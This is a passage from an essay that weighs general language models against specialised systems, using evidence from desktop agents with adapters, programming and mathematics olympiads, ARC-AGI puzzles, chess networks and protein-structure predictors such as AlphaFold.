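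*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers at the chip company Nvidia, applies this reasoning to AI agents. It argues that most agents use a language model for a few repetitive jobs, such as filling in a form or choosing which program to call, and don't need its full breadth. According to the paper, running a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper doesn't test whether specialised models do these jobs as well as general ones.

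In May 2026, Kim, Kim and Hwang ran such a test on agents that operate desktop software (*Learn from Weaknesses*). They took EvoCUA-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that could already use a computer, and left its weights unchanged. For each of eight applications or groups of system tools, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's calculations. When the user switches from a spreadsheet to an image editor, the system keeps the same model and changes only the adapter.

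Adapters are small because they store each change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For example, a table of 4,096 × 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. Kim and colleagues used adapters of rank 32, so the thin tables would measure 4,096 × 32 and 32 × 4,096. Together they would have about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many as the full table.

The training data came from the small model's failures. The researchers kept the tasks that it failed but a stronger model succeeded at. Another language model summarised the mistakes and wrote new tasks to expose more of them. People wrote only ten starting tasks for each application, and training took less than five hours on one processor.

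| Model | Average success on the eight groups of tasks |
|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 50.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B with adapters | 62.2% |
| EvoCUA-32B, the stronger model that supplied the examples | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.5% |

The adapters brought the small model almost level with a model four times its size, which it beat on three of the eight tasks. It also beat both large general models at image editing, scoring 82% against 73% for Kimi and 69% for Claude. But it scored only 41% on spreadsheets, against 81% for Kimi and 74% for Claude. Anthropic and others have since released stronger general models.

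The small model is the better buy when failures are cheap to fix. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with the adapted model and $10 with Kimi, a tenfold difference at the low end of Belcak and colleagues' range (the real prices would be far lower, but only the ratio matters). Kimi succeeds about 17 percentage points more often, so the extra $9 is worth it if a failure costs more than about $52 to fix. A wrong formula in a company's accounts could easily cost that much, but a badly cropped photograph probably wouldn't.

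The method also reduces the narrow system's greatest disadvantage, the work of developing a separate model for each task. The eight specialists share the skills that are hard to develop, including reading the screen, clicking and typing, and each adapter adds only what is specific to its application. They are also partly a product of broader models, because a larger agent demonstrated the tasks for their training and a general language model checked the results.

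Kim and colleagues suggest that a company could keep a library of adapters and switch between them, but leave a systematic test of this to future work. Testing whether separate adapters are better than a shared one would also require training a single adapter on all eight datasets and comparing it with the eight adapters trained on one dataset each. If the single adapter did as well, there would be little reason to keep the tasks apart.

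## General models against specialised systems in mathematics, programming and puzzles

Programming and mathematics contests are useful for comparing general models with specialised systems because every entrant attempts the same new problems and is scored on the same scale. A system built for a contest usually combines domain knowledge, in a hand-designed procedure, with narrow training on contest problems. A general model that overtakes such a system supports the broad-model claim only if it outperforms the narrow training as well as the procedure.

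### o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI compared two of its own reasoning models in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025). Reasoning models are language models that learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. One of the two, o1-ioi, was a version of the general model o1 that OpenAI prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Contestants have ten hours to solve six problems and can submit up to 50 programs for each. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among its subtasks.

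OpenAI first gave o1 more reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. Its engineers then designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Have the model write random test inputs, along with checks that the inputs obey the rules of the problem. Keep 256 inputs that pass at least three quarters of the checks.
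3. Run every program on these inputs, and group together the programs whose outputs all match.
4. Score each group with a learned measure of quality, and subtract penalties for failed tests. The engineers tuned the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.
5. Submit the best program from the best group for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points and placed in the 49th percentile. Choosing its 50 submissions at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but its selection procedure recovered only a little over a quarter of the points that random selection missed.

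A version of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions each. It received each problem whole and wrote about 1,000 programs to solve it. OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. People chose that rule too, but it uses no knowledge of programming contests.

The old procedure had become unnecessary partly because o3 had learned to do similar checks itself. When it was hard to tell whether an efficient program was correct, o3 often wrote a simpler, slower program, ran both on small inputs and compared the answers. It learned this strategy during reinforcement learning, without anyone designing it for the contest.

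OpenAI also tested its models on past contests from Codeforces, a website that rates programmers in much the same way as chess players.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a language model without reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra programming training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
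| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The extra training raised o1's rating by 134 points, and the hand-designed selection procedure added another 407. The procedure therefore accounted for most of the full o1-ioi system's advantage over o1. o3 was rated 510 points higher still, so under the usual rating formula it would beat the full o1-ioi system about 95% of the time.

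The comparison has several confounds. o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version given the olympiad problems was newer than the one tested on Codeforces and had more recent training data. OpenAI also tested that version after the contest, although its training data ended before the contest. To measure how much the procedure still helped, OpenAI would have had to run o3 with and without it.

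This result is a good example of the bitter lesson but weaker evidence for broad models. If much of o3's additional reinforcement learning was on programming, it may have had more practice at programming than o1-ioi did. The result does show that o3 didn't have to be specialised for contests to win. The same line of models also improved at ordinary software work. An early version of o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults.

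### NVIDIA's olympiad system

Eighteen months later, a specialised system set a new record. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 olympiad problems. The best human contestant scored 498.27, and the gold threshold was 361.12. NVIDIA ran the system during the contest, with the same limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the official results.

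Ficek and colleagues trained two of NVIDIA's Nemotron language models on programming. The smaller one, Nano-CC, has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. The larger one, Ultra-CC, has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. Both learned mainly by imitating solutions that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another company's general model, wrote for 22,000 contest problems.

The models then worked inside a procedure called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the procedure picks ten to submit. To avoid ten copies of the same idea, it repeatedly chooses the program that differs most from those already chosen:

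$$c_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{c \notin C}\; \min_{z \in C}\,[1 - \mathrm{sim}(c,z)].$$

Here $C$ is the set of programs chosen so far, and $\mathrm{sim}(c,z)$ measures how similar programs $c$ and $z$ are. The procedure then groups the remaining programs around these ten and submits the most promising member of each group.

The contest returns a score for each subtask, and contestants keep their best score on each. Suppose one program scores 20, 0 and 30 points on three subtasks, and another scores 0, 25 and 30. The best scores are then 20, 25 and 30, for a total of 75. In the next round, the model receives these combined scores and three of the earlier programs, so it can work on the subtasks where points are still missing. On the 2025 olympiad problems, this raised Ultra-CC's average score from 343.9 after one round to 502.0 after five.

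GenCorrect has less contest knowledge built in than o1-ioi's procedure, because it lets the model decide which subtasks to work on. For the live contest, though, Ficek and colleagues added steps similar to o1-ioi's. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs, along with test inputs and a scoring script to choose among them. The team also compressed the model's weights so that it could make more attempts. This let it write programs 3.7 times as fast, but lowered its score on single attempts at the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. The team used up to 760 graphics processors.

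These additions may not have mattered much. In five runs after the contest, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score was only about 14 points above that average and within the range.

The results without GenCorrect are more informative about narrow training. The table gives single-attempt scores on the 2025 olympiad, the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems.

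| Model | Training | Olympiad | University contest | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | General | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano-CC | Programming | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | General | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra-CC | Programming | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | General | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

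Narrow training greatly improved the small model. Nano-CC beat the general version of Ultra at the olympiad, even though Ultra uses about 18 times as many parameters for each token. But GLM 5.2, a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat both of NVIDIA's programming models on all three tests. Ficek and colleagues then used GLM 5.2 as the teacher for Ultra-CC, which raised Ultra-CC's olympiad score from 50.7% to 59.4%, still below GLM 5.2's score.

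Most of the specialists' improvement also came from general models. Starting from the ordinary Nano model, 30 steps of reinforcement learning on programming raised its olympiad score only from 21.7% to 24.9%. Training it to imitate DeepSeek's solutions raised the score to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning after that added less than two points. More reinforcement learning might have achieved more, but within this budget it helped much less than imitating a good general model.

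The NVIDIA system therefore depended on a general teacher, a specialised student and a designed search to beat the best human. GLM 5.2 was not part of the live comparison, so the result doesn't count against general models. Ficek and colleagues could find out whether the specialised student contributed anything beyond speed and convenience by running GLM 5.2 inside GenCorrect on the same problems.

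### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each, and contestants write full proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialised systems together scored 28 points in 2024, one short of a gold medal.

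The first system, AlphaProof, combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. It solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest, which only five students solved. During the contest, it trained on variations of the problems until it could solve the originals.

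AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. A language model proposed extra points or lines to add to the diagram, and a hand-built symbolic engine worked out what followed from them. For this problem, the model proposed one point, which created the similar triangles that the proof needed. The system used a special language for stating geometry problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that the developers extended this language to cover 88% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. With other improvements, the system could solve 84% of all the geometry problems from those years. More searching could not solve the 12% that the language could not express.

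People had to translate the 2024 problems into formal language before either system could start, and some solutions took up to three days. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

In 2025 language models did better without translators or formal languages. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of DeepMind's Gemini scored 35 points, the gold threshold that year. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit. The olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs but didn't check how the system had produced them.

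DeepMind still prepared Gemini for the contest. It gave the model extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions, and general hints on how to approach olympiad problems. Between the two contests, DeepMind replaced narrow models with a broad one, and most of what it abandoned was hand-designed machinery, including the symbolic engine and the formal languages.

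OpenAI also announced a score of 35, though it did not enter officially, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Its experimental model worked without tools or internet access, and three former olympiad medallists graded the proofs. Alex Wei, who led the work, told Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that the team wanted methods that would work outside mathematics. His colleague Sheryl Hsu said the new capabilities were not in GPT-5, OpenAI's next public model. The result was therefore better evidence for general methods than for any publicly available general model. Noam Brown, also on the team, called the computing power "very expensive", according to GDN Online.

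Two months after the mathematics result, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the ICPC programming finals, according to *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025). One family of models could now compete at this level in both mathematics and programming, although DeepMind may have used different versions for the two contests.

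The evidence for a single broad model became much stronger in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a general model released that July, reports a score of 42 out of 42. The model worked without tools or a surrounding program to guide it. It wrote four separate solutions to each problem, and a panel of three other language models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then graded one solution to each problem, which Anthropic had chosen in advance, and gave each full marks. One solution needed a retry at a lower setting because the model ran out of space for its answer.

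Anthropic arranged its own grading, but other companies had official results. The Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) submitted its language model dots-note-3.0 to the organisers. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that it was the first AI model to score full marks. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia, according to The Standard. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored full marks.

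| Year | System | Score | Specialised help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Formal languages, human translators, a symbolic engine and narrow training |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Extra mathematics training, curated solutions and hints |
| 2026 | Nemotron olympiad system | 30 | Olympiad training, search and verification |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | No tools or guiding program |

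The 2026 results are useful for comparison because the third system in the table did not get a perfect score. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes this system, another from NVIDIA, which combines a Nemotron model trained on olympiad mathematics with a search for proofs and a panel of verifiers. It officially scored 30 points, one more than the gold threshold. Claude Opus 5 scored 12 points more than this system, which had both narrow training and a designed procedure. The same general model also writes software, answers medical questions and operates desktop computers.

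The two models probably differ in many other ways, including how much compute their developers spent. A fair test of narrow training would compare Opus 5 with a model developed on the same budget but trained on mathematics alone. Even that model could not have scored higher than 42, the maximum. The Standard also reports that the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four advanced models, including one from Axiom Math, a startup that specialises in mathematics, and that all four scored 42. The contest is now too easy to show whether the best general models are better than the best specialists.

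The contest can still separate weaker systems. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares five models on the 2026 problems, each in several harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. When GLM 5.2 moved from its provider's own harness to AutoFyn, its score rose from 20.7 to 32.0, which took it past the gold threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points, and Claude Fable 5 already had full marks in both harnesses, so its score could not rise. The models below Fable did not solve the third problem in any of 18 runs, whichever harness they used.

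A good procedure made up for some of a weaker model's limitations, but the strongest model didn't need it, which fits Sutton's pattern. The best models may benefit from a harness again on harder problems.

### Research mathematics

General models have since gone well beyond contest problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. Astra has also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. It is a general model, since OpenAI also reports leading results in software engineering, web browsing, cybersecurity and professional work.

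Claude Opus 5 did similarly well on ArXivMath, a test made up of questions with definite answers, based on results from recent mathematics papers. According to Anthropic, it scored 90.8% on the 49 questions from June 2026, compared with 86.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tools raised Opus 5's score only to 91.3%, so nearly all of its ability on this test came from its weights.

These results contradict the expectation that research mathematics would need a purpose-built system. They did not involve a specialised competitor, so they can't show that a narrow model with similar resources would have done worse. Questions with a definite answer also give fast, clear feedback, whereas choosing which theorem is worth proving does not.

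Specialised systems may remain useful even if general models find most of the proofs. Luong and Lockhart wrote in 2025 that DeepMind was still developing AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, and they expected agents that combine fluent language with formally verified reasoning to become valuable tools. A general model could write a proof and have Lean check it. Lean would then be a narrow component of the deployed system, used to guarantee correctness rather than to supply mathematical ability.

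### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) is a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how well a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. In the first two versions, each task shows several pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to find the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input. For example, the rule might be to mirror the grid and turn its red squares blue.

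In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which scored 41% on public tasks from ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model has. Sapient attributed the result to a brain-inspired design in which one part of the network handled slow planning and another handled fast, detailed computation. A small specialised model seemed to be doing what ordinarily required a much larger general one.

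ARC Prize, which runs the tests, checked this result in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks, which ARC Prize called impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then removed or replaced parts of the system to find out what mattered.

HRM's brain-inspired design contributed little. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned its settings. The simpler method of feeding HRM's answer back into the model for refinement mattered more. Allowing one refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Training with these repeated passes helped even when the model had only one pass at test time.

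Later work supports this. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) describes how the Tiny Recursive Model replaced HRM's two parts with one small network applied repeatedly, and matched or exceeded the performance of more complex designs. This is a small but clear success for general methods, because the model still needed HRM's extra computation but could drop the structure that came from a theory of the brain.

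HRM was also narrower than its score suggests. When ARC Prize trained it only on the example pairs from the 400 test tasks, leaving out 560 other tasks that Sapient had included, its score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of its performance came from training on the tasks in the test. HRM had not seen the test answers, but it had learned each task's rule from that task's examples during training instead of working it out when it met a new puzzle.

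Each task and each altered copy of it had an identifying number, which HRM used to look up a learned entry. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that this entry is the only connection between a task's examples and its test grid. According to *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026), the table of entries contains most of the learned parameters in models of this type. HRM would have to be trained again before it could attempt a new puzzle.

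The altered copies also contained domain knowledge. Sapient made 1,000 versions of each task by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids, much as AlphaGo Zero's developers had used the symmetries of a Go board. ARC Prize found that 300 copies worked almost as well, and that 30 came within four percentage points of the best score. The model also answered several versions of each puzzle and used a vote to choose its final answer. Voting made little difference to HRM, but Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that it accounted for much of the Tiny Recursive Model's performance.

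HRM never overtook the best general models. A pre-release version of o3 had already scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at a low setting and 88% at a high one, as *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) notes. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In this case, general models beat a system with both a specialised architecture and narrow training. Opus 5's score was also only about 7% lower on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, while HRM's was more than 90% lower.

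Specialised systems remained cheaper for some time. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, gives the example of NVARC, which won a public competition by scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. HRM cost $1.48 per task on ARC-AGI-1, mostly because it had to train on the tasks during the run. Someone with a very large number of easy puzzles and little money could sensibly have chosen a narrow system.

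### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. HRM's approach is difficult to use here because it needs solved examples of each task to train on. General models also struggled at first. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, and its successor, Opus 5, held the record in July 2026 with 30.2%.

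ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra then scored 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. In that harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
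|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's features, Astra scored higher on its lowest setting than on its highest setting without them. It also finished faster and used fewer tokens. A way of preserving earlier reasoning contains no knowledge of mazes, guards or any other part of the games, and people could use it for almost any long task. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% therefore didn't come from people building in domain knowledge, but the higher score measures a deployed system rather than the weights alone.

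ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more trial and error than people, even when the systems succeeded. To set a baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players took on each level. With OpenAI's features and the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so its advantage did not come from trying everything.

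No specialised system took part in this comparison, so it shows only that the model beat a human baseline. The result is still strong evidence of breadth, because the games were unfamiliar and the model had to learn each one while playing. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not regard the score as proof of artificial general intelligence.

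In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened and corrected them. For longer games, it built small software libraries that were useful only for those games. Chess programmers in the 1990s also wrote specialised programs for a single game, but here the general model worked out each game's rules and wrote the programs itself.

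## Narrow learned systems against general models in chess, proteins and weather

General models have caught up with specialised systems in mathematics, programming and puzzles, but in chess they are still far behind. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, plays chess about as well as a decent club player. A network with 240 million weights, trained only on chess, plays better than a typical grandmaster. The best-known learned systems for protein structures and weather are narrow too. Their developers have mostly compared them with one another or with conventional programs, so we know much less about how well a general model would do at these tasks.

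### Language models at chess

The independent website chessbenchllm rates language models on the scale of the online chess site Lichess, using opponents of known strength as anchors. A model sends one move at a time. It gets one more try after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. The table gives some of the ratings from November 2026. Maia is a family of chess networks that imitate human players of a given level.

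| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high reasoning | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| Maia-1900 | 1816 | Anchor | 262 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023) | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | Anchor | 537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
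| o3 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |

A lead of $d$ rating points gives an expected score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Astra should therefore score about 98% against o3, which OpenAI released 17 months earlier. Most of the intervals are wide, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but the improvement since 2025 is much too large to be chance.

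*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100 and that some lost to random play. The paper appeared in July 2026 but tested older models. Based on chessbenchllm's ratings, Astra should score about 89% against Maia-1100.

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that does no reasoning before it answers, has a chess rating level with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though GPT-5.6 Sol is far better at almost everything else. This is likely because GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's training text contained a great many game records, which would mean that the data mattered more than general ability.

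Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests single moves instead of whole games. A program plays six random moves for each side, then lets Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. It keeps positions where the player missed the one best move, and discards most of those where that move was an obvious capture. When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, no frontier model reached 40%. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol led with 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Epoch AI also gave 20 of the puzzles to each of five people, and the best two, one of whom had a US rating of 2400, solved 75%. AI models scored 5.4 points lower on this sample than on the full set, so the sample was slightly harder. Epoch AI released a second version in October 2026 and calls the new scores broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable.

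Chess ratings from different sources can't be combined. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated up to 2178 on chessbenchllm, and The Aggregate Digest lists it at 1874 on another leaderboard. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists it at 1511 on a third. The sites use different opponents, rules and anchors, so a fair comparison with a specialist needs both players on one scale.

### Networks that only play chess

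DeepMind researchers trained a chess-only transformer in 2024. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) describes it as learning from billions of moves, each with a value attached. The chess engine Stockfish supplied the values. The network predicts the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction without looking any further ahead.

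The largest version had 270 million weights and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs it reached 2299, so its rating too depends on the opponents. The training data contained 15.3 billion values, and Stockfish took a twentieth of a second to compute each one, or about 24 years in total on one processor. Few fields have anything that can label data this quickly.

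The network did no search of its own, but it learned from a program that searches. The team had moved most of the search from play to training, where it had to be done only once. The result is a good example of a general method (an ordinary transformer with a large dataset) producing a narrow model.

Even a very small network can do well with this kind of data. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million weights, only on positions and their best moves. It solved more puzzles than two language models that other teams had adapted to chess, although both are over 100 times larger. For one of these, C1, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to reproduce a chess expert system's reasoning in words. This raised its puzzle score from near zero to 48.1%, higher than that of any open-source model they tested. C1 had more to learn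 because it can also explain its moves, which KinGPT can't do, but KinGPT is the better choice for anyone who only wants the right move.

Leela, AlphaZero's open-source counterpart, now also uses a transformer, with a separate token for each of the 64 squares and other parts of the design adapted to the board. The change added over 100 rating points, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. Building a little chess knowledge into a network's architecture still helps, even when the network learns all its strategy.

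### Queen

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Princeton researchers Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) attached a Leela chess network to a small general language model, SmolLM3-3B, which allows a comparison on one scale. The combined model, Queen, has 4 billion weights. It chooses a move and explains the choice in English. Leela processes the position, and connecting layers let SmolLM3-3B use Leela's internal calculations to write the answer.

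They trained it in three stages:

1. They trained only the connecting layers and some new tokens, on questions that a program could answer, while the two networks stayed fixed. The questions began with where the pieces stand, went on to which moves and captures are possible, and ended with positions up to eight moves ahead. The language model got new tokens for the squares and pieces, partly because it already knew other meanings for words such as "bishop" and "knight".
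2. They fine-tuned Queen on examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had written explanations for 15,000 positions.
3. They ran seven rounds of self-improvement. In each one, Queen proposed three promising moves for a position and explained the position that followed each of them. Another language model combined these into a better explanation of the original position. Stockfish checked the moves, and Queen then trained on the explanations that passed.

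The third stage resembles AlphaZero's training, except that the search improves a paragraph of English as well as the choice of move. Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds. The ratings below for other systems are from the paper, and Leela's is from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| The Leela network alone | 2987 |
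| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

Leela, a narrow model, has a clear measured lead and should score about 99% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general model in the table. Google has since released Gemini 4, but its best rating on chessbenchllm is only 65 points above its predecessor's, well within the margin of error.

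Small differences in accuracy per move lead to large differences in rating. On positions from ordinary human games, Queen avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time and Sol 86.8%. If every move carried the same independent risk, Queen would play 40 moves without a serious mistake in 31% of games ($0.971^{40}$) and Sol in about 0.3% ($0.868^{40}$).

The specialist also takes far less computation to run. At two operations per weight for each token, Leela needs roughly 2 × 240 million × 64 tokens, or 31 billion operations, to evaluate a position. A language model that used 10 billion weights for each token would exceed that by its second token, and reasoning models generate thousands of tokens before they choose a move.

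Bhaskar and colleagues tested a version of Queen without Leela after the second stage of training. It rated 514, which was 1,268 points below the complete model at that stage (1782). Novaknown reported a loss of 2,183 points because it compared the 514 with the complete model's later rating. The true loss at the second stage could be larger than 1,268, because 514 is probably the lowest rating the test could give. C1 has the same rating after losing all 32 of its games. A version of Queen that kept Leela but skipped the first stage of training also rated 514, so Leela was no use to the language model until the model had learned to read Leela's output. Nobody ran the seven rounds without Leela, so we can't tell how high a rating the language model could have reached by itself.

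Each rating is based on 32 games against eight chess engines. Even against evenly matched opponents, 32 wins and losses would leave the rating uncertain by about 120 points either way. Queen's lead over Gemini is much larger than this, but its small deficit to the median grandmaster could be due to chance.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tried the second stage without a frontier model, replacing Sol's explanations with sentences that a program filled in from Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation. This version was 333 points stronger after the second stage and 408 points stronger one round later, but only 151 points stronger after two more rounds. The handwritten chess knowledge helped a lot early on and less later, which fits Sutton's pattern, though part of the change could be chance.

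Putting its chess into words makes Queen a weaker player than the Leela network inside it, against which it would score about 16%. Sol, acting as the judge, gave Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and gave its own 3.61. Sol isn't an ideal judge of its own explanations, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that Queen sometimes describes tactics that aren't on the board. They suspect that such mistakes survive each round and become training material for the next. The general model still seems better at the part of the job that depends on language.

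None of this proves that breadth makes a model worse at chess. Chess specialists train on billions of positions, and the developers of a general model have little reason to train so heavily on one game. DeepMind's *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2025) describes a somewhat broader player, a single transformer trained on chess, Fischer random chess, Connect Four and Hex. With search, it reached grandmaster level at chess. A general model might do the same given the data. But with so much chess data available, training on other subjects adds little, and a broad model would probably at best match the specialists.

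### From AlphaFold 2 to SimpleFold

Protein structures are scarcer than chess positions, which gives built-in knowledge more chance to help. A structure predictor has to work out the position of each atom in a folded protein from the order of the amino acids, the units of its chain. DeepMind put a good deal of knowledge about this problem into AlphaFold 2:

1. The system looks up related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in space.
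2. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and updates the entries in triangles. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)
3. It places the amino acids as rigid pieces with a geometric form of attention, then passes its answer through the network again several times, a step called recycling.
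4. Late in training, a penalty discourages impossible bonds and overlapping atoms.

In the 2020 round of CASP, a competition to predict protein structures that experimenters haven't yet published, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best system. DeepMind also retrained the network with parts removed. Removing the geometric attention alone made little difference, but removing both that and recycling, which feeds the network's output back in for repeated passes, greatly reduced accuracy. Repeated passes could therefore replace some of the built-in geometry.

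AlphaFold 3 (2024) had to handle DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules as well as proteins, and rigid pieces designed for amino acids didn't suit all of these. DeepMind replaced the geometric part with a diffusion model, which starts with atoms in random positions and gradually removes the noise. It also dropped the penalties for impossible bonds and greatly reduced the processing of related sequences, but kept the triangle updates.

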